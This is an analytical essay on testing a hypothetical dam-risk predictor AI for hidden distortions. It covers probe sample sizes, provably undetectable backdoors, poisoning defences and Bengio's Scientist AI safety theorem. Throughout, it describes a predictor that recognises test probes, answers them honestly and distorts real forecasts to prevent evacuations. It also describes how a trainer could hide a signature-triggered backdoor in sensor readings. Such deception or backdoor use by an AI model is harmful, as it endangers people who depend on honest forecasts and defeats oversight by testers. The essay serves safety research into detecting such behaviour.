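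Choosing which queries to test helps if the tester can guess where the distortions are. Suppose one query in a thousand concerns an evacuation, and the predictor distorts its answers to half of those. Five probes about evacuations would have about a 97% chance of finding a distortion, while it would take about 6,000 random probes to have a similar chance. Srivastava's worst case removes this advantage by scattering the affected queries at random. If a fraction e of queries get distorted answers, the chance that m probes find a distortion is then at most m × e, however the tester chooses them.

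Meeting a distortion isn't the same as noticing it, because honest answers also vary between arms. To detect an average shift of δ when the gap between arms has a standard deviation of σ, the tester needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

pairs. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. For a shift of 0.02 (2 percentage points) and a standard deviation of 0.10, n is 196.

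Disguising the probes better reduces the number of pairs the tester needs, but even a perfect disguise requires 196. If the predictor recognises half of the probes and answers those honestly, the average shift falls to 0.01 and the tester needs four times as many pairs, or 784. If it recognises nine in ten, the tester needs 19,600.

Averages are almost useless for finding rare distortions. A 4-point shift in one pair out of a thousand moves the average by 0.004 points, which would take about 49 million pairs to detect. The tester could instead repeat each pair until that pair's average is precise enough. If all the noise comes from sampling, 49 repeats of a pair would reveal a 4-point shift 80% of the time. But testing 3,000 pairs this way would take 147,000 runs and produce about 150 false alarms to investigate.

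### Backdoors that testing can't find

A dishonest trainer can make a model's misbehaviour much harder to find by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output when the input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal. The proofs concern classifiers, which choose between categories, but a dam forecast with a 10% threshold also sorts dams into two categories.

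If a tester can only send queries and read answers, the result applies to any training procedure. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of cryptography depends on this assumption. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the model. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, it overrides the model's answer. A contractor who trained the dam predictor could hide a signature in the last decimal places of the seepage readings and change a forecast from 30% to 8%. Without the secret key, the district couldn't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

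The result for testers who can read all the weights and training data is narrower. It covers certain networks with a single hidden layer of random features, and its main version holds if some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. This backdoor is easy to steal because the same secret key activates it when added to any input.

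Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness in the lattice-based version, which is that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the person who planted the backdoor. They construct a stronger backdoor for deep networks that have a fixed random first layer and limits on how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing which is which. The key lets its owner find two very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find such a pair.

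*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same definitions to models whose workings the trainer has made unreadable by scrambling them. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can flag a backdoor's trigger when it arrives, without having found the backdoor by testing. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, because defence is impossible if the attacker can choose the trigger. An efficient defence then exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the much broader class of all reasonably small circuits.

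*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Its method for cleaning a whole model assumes that the correct answers follow a certain kind of mathematical pattern, and it is unclear whether spillway failures do.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels on training examples. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger, the same procedure can teach a defender to do so with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacked models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret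 combination of all 16 numbers, neither did better than chance. The attacked models had mostly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

Even with white-box access, the defender still needs to obtain examples of triggers. A tester who has never caught the dam predictor distorting a forecast has no such examples.

### Planted triggers and accidental goals

These theorems show that no efficient test can expose every possible backdoor, but a planted trigger differs from a goal that arises by accident in training. Goldwasser and colleagues note that ordinary queries must almost never contain a planted trigger, or the altered model would stop looking normal. The trigger does harm when somebody with the key sends it. Nobody has a key to an accidental goal, so it does harm only if real queries set it off. The tester can copy those queries from the log and, if T is 0, will meet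 the distortion at the same rate as the district does.

An accidental goal is also less likely to depend on cryptography. Known cryptographic backdoors require a trainer to deliberately choose the model's function, its weights or its random numbers. In Kaneko's experiment, training on thousands of labelled triggers failed to teach the models a rule based on a hard secret, and ordinary training seems even less likely to produce such a rule by chance. But the theorem covers only triggers introduced through labels, and an accidental goal could come from the model's general knowledge without any labelled triggers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

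An accidental goal could be harder to find than a planted backdoor in one respect. A defender can block a backdoor by reconstructing the fixed rule it follows, but a goal-directed predictor that reasons about its situation needs no such rule. If the tester removes job numbers as a cue, the predictor may use the new sensor readings instead, and it could take a landslide that nobody foresaw as a sign that the query is real.

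## Does the Scientist AI design make such probes unnecessary?

The Scientist AI design does not yet make such probes unnecessary. Since outside testing can't find every hidden distortion, Bengio and colleagues propose to train the predictor in a way that is very unlikely to produce one. They prove an upper bound on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor, but the bound is reassuring only if two quantities are small, which they argue but do not prove. LawZero makes the stronger claim that this training "does not produce a schemer", though it grants that some of the assumptions need stress-testing.

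### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence invariance has an informal and a formal version. The informal version is the rule described earlier, that training never favours a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of its deployed answers.

Training can still include future events as things to predict. If the predictor puts the risk at 3% with the reservoir lowered and the correct posterior is 6%, training can correct it. But training must not reward the 3% answer for keeping the town in place. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compares the intended result to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

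Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training objective into one part for learning explanations from the fixed data and another for using those explanations to forecast the future. Corrections to the forecasts never change the explanations, so the predictor can't adopt a belief because of its consequences. They haven't yet worked out whether this split satisfies the formal version.

### Reshuffling the future

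The formal version starts from all the ways the world might go, each with its prior probability. A shuffle, written σ, swaps possible worlds that share the same past, in a way that leaves the prior unchanged. For example, it might turn heads into tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and adjust everything that follows from the toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

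Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where σx and σy are the context and the proposition after the swap.

The honest posterior passes, because it depends only on the prior and on past data, and a shuffle changes neither. A useless predictor that always answers 50% also passes. A half-trained predictor will almost certainly fail, because its ordinary errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the symmetry requirement only to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. An objective that rewarded one future over an equally probable one would break this rule, since swapping the two futures would change which one was rewarded.

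They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the forecast that the system releases, kept between 25% and 75%. Releasing any forecast in that range makes it accurate, so the predictor could steer the marker without losing accuracy.

Under their assumptions about the prior, swapping left and right is a shuffle. A consequence-invariant predictor at position z must then satisfy

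Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Suppose a predictor favours position +5. At −3 it would give a step to the right a 75% chance, but the rule then forces it to give a step to the right a 25% chance at +3, which pushes the marker away from +5. It can pull the marker towards +5 on the right side of zero only if it pulls equally hard towards −5 on the left, so it cannot pull steadily towards +5 from every position.

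The rule does not exclude a pull towards zero. Answers of 25% at +3 and 75% at −3 satisfy the equation, because the mirror leaves zero where it is. The protection also depends on how many shuffles map the favoured event to a separate event that the predictor's queries can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

The caveat matters for the dam example. Towns stay put most of the time, so no simple swap connects "the town leaves" with "the town stays". Finer shuffles of chance events exist, but they may pair events that ordinary language has no words for. The symmetry therefore probably constrains a preference about evacuations less than a preference about the marker.

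### Counting dangerous predictors

The safety theorem concerns the whole time people use the predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a designated harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers.

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the share within a band. At every step of training,

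P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of getting a dangerous predictor is an average of those shares, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it can't exceed the same limit. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the overall probability is at most one in a million.

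The case for a small R_shell is geometric. A predictor can be wrong by a given amount in an enormous number of ways, and few of them serve any particular harm. In an idealised version, the errors on d queries form an arrow that points in a random direction, and m of the d dimensions matter for the harm. On average, a fraction b = m/d of the squared error falls on those m dimensions. The chance that a larger fraction v or more falls on them is at most

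exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))]).

With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter, the average is 1%, and the chance of 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹³.

The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence invariance. No training signal points towards the dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only if danger happened to be linked to something that does affect training, such as the shape of the loss.

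The argument also assumes, separately, that the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks releases one at a time, so ten releases that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass a threshold of 1. If the increases add up, they raise the risk from 0.5% to about 98%, even though every forecast was honest.

A simpler result holds even if C_bad is not small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior and is then as safe as that posterior. This gives no assurance about a predictor whose training stopped earlier, as all real training does.

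### Ten thousand errors, or one habit

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the scale with a predictor that acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm they consider is severe damage to many previously healthy users, which they suppose takes 100 wrongly approved messages for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

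They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that show the whole pattern of errors, however those errors are related. This matters for selective distortion because a single habit could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million within some band underrates harm whenever a query looks real, and this is enough to cause the harm, then R_shell is at least one in a million, no matter how many errors the harm requires.

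They reply that the pattern must be rare whatever produces it. A selective distorter has to stay accurate on most queries, misjudge harm on the ones that matter, and err in the useful direction each time, and training rewards none of this. This is a reasonable argument that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor by luck. But the geometric argument counts patterns of answers, while training produces networks, and a network may fairly easily encode a habit that looks like an extraordinary coincidence in a table of answers. Their more detailed bound includes a term for how strongly random initial weights are biased towards dangerous patterns, but they don't give a measured value for it.

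### Distortions that cost almost nothing

A predictor that distorts its answers only to rare queries barely raises its loss. If the loss is the average squared error over the training queries, reporting 8% where the honest posterior is 12% adds 0.04², or 0.0016, to the loss on that query. If 1% of training queries concern safety and the predictor distorts its answers to one in 10,000 of those by this amount, its average loss rises by 1.6 billionths. An ordinary error of one percentage point on every query would raise the loss about 60,000 times as much.

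This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how many of the predictors with the same loss are dangerous, but it does weaken the case for a small R_shell. At a given loss, errors tend to be largest where they add least to the loss. In the idealised picture, queries with a ten-thousandth of the usual weight would typically have errors 100 times as large. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that add little to the loss. Their safeguard is the minimum share of safety queries in training, but it protects those queries as a group, and a predictor's distortions could be confined to a small part of the group.

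In the extreme case, the distorted queries never come up in training. *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) shows that two models can agree on everything in the training data and still differ in safety elsewhere. Only a preference built in beforehand can separate such models, and whoever builds it in must already know which behaviour is safe. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same point with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, safe and saferous behaviour fit the training data equally well. For the dam, the condition could be that no real evacuation depends on the answer.

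Bengio and colleagues' training objective would, in principle, make such probes unnecessary. It reaches its minimum only when the predictor matches the honest posterior on every permitted query, including those nobody has yet asked, so a saferous predictor is never optimal. They say that this turns generalising from training to real use into an optimisation problem. In practice, a training run can sample only a tiny fraction of the permitted queries, and nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so an honest predictor and a saferous one could finish training with the same measured loss.

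The argument may not cover a single shift from 12% to 8% in the forecast for dam D, because the theorem is meant for harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A difference of four percentage points in one forecast could be enough to keep people from evacuating a town below a failing spillway.

### Goals hidden inside the network

The earlier worry that a goal-seeking process could form inside the network's weights also remains. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that predicts best is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. One commenter objects that the post's examples begin with an agent already trapped in a box, whereas people normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating.

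The Scientist AI's main defence is to make the predictor show its reasoning. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on a query, such as "there is a cavity under the spillway". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system combines them into an answer. If hidden goals shape the reasoning and the predictor can express them in words, they should appear in these statements, where people can read them. A rationale that merely sounds plausible should incur the consistency penalties described earlier. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make goals harder to hide and easier to discover.

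The Scientist AI design only partially solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it represents internally. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that no statement expresses. They say their guarantees don't require a full solution, because a hidden process must either appear in the explanations or produce a sustained, coordinated pattern of errors, and the theorem covers the second case. But they describe that pattern as high in loss, and a distortion confined to rare queries need not have high loss. The theorem could still cover such a distortion if predictors that have it are rare among those with low loss, so the argument again depends on R_shell.

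### Testing the argument itself

Bengio and colleagues don't claim that testing can settle whether their assumptions hold. They say that consequence invariance is difficult to test or certify from a system's outside behaviour, and hope to guarantee it by the way they write the objective. For R_shell, they propose an experiment that could prove them wrong:

1. Measure the loss of many networks with random weights, and of many independently trained ones.
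2. Pick narrow bands of loss, especially those where training tends to end up.
3. Search each band for dangerous predictors, using adversarial testers.

Sampling could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but it couldn't confirm the claim. As with rare distortions, even 3,000 clean results would be consistent with about one dangerous predictor in 1,000. The low-loss bands that matter are also hard to sample, because a network with random weights almost never forecasts well enough to land in one. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for this.

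Researchers could also look for signs that C_bad is large. Within a band, they could test whether quantities that influence training, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous. If so, training could lead to those networks by accident.

Both experiments require testers to recognise a dangerous predictor. A predictor that distorts its answers only in real use would pass as safe, and the testers would underestimate R_shell. The argument from training can't replace good probes, because testers need such probes to check the argument.

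Nobody seems to have run these experiments yet, and a brief search found no trained prototype of the full design. When LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA in late July, it said the resources would be essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. The search also found no published criticism of the theorem, though there is older criticism of the general proposal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, for example, argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that success would lead to the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

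Bengio himself treats the design as one safeguard among several. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) place the predictor alongside independent verification, software controls and monitoring. They also propose monitors that receive a copy of an agent's activity through a one-way channel, because a capable agent might notice ordinary monitoring and change its behaviour.

### What a stakes probe adds

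According to Bengio and colleagues, a shuffle can catch a violation of consequence invariance only if it moves the relevant events. A stakes probe can supply such a shuffle. Suppose a fair coin, tossed after the training data end, decides whether the answer goes to the evacuation office or to a training exercise. Swapping heads and tails swaps the two arms without changing anything about the spillway. A consequence-invariant predictor that is given the result of the toss must therefore give the same answer in both arms.

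A gap between the arms still wouldn't prove that the predictor has a goal, because only the training process has to respect the symmetry, and a single trained predictor could break it by accident. The gap would be more serious if independently trained predictors all shifted in the direction that prevents evacuations. Accidental errors should differ from one training run to the next, so a shared shift would suggest that something in the data or the training favours it.

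How much a probe's result should change a tester's mind depends on how much they trust the argument. Suppose a district thinks there is a 90% chance that the argument's assumptions hold, in which case it treats the danger as negligible. If they don't hold, it thinks there is a 20% chance that the predictor is dangerous. The overall chance of danger is then 2%. Suppose also that the probe exposes half of all dangerous predictors and gives a false alarm for one in 1,000 of the rest. A pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%, and a failure raises it to about 91%. If dangerous predictors usually recognise the probe, so that it exposes only one in twenty, a pass lowers the chance only to about 1.9%, and a failure raises it to about 51%.
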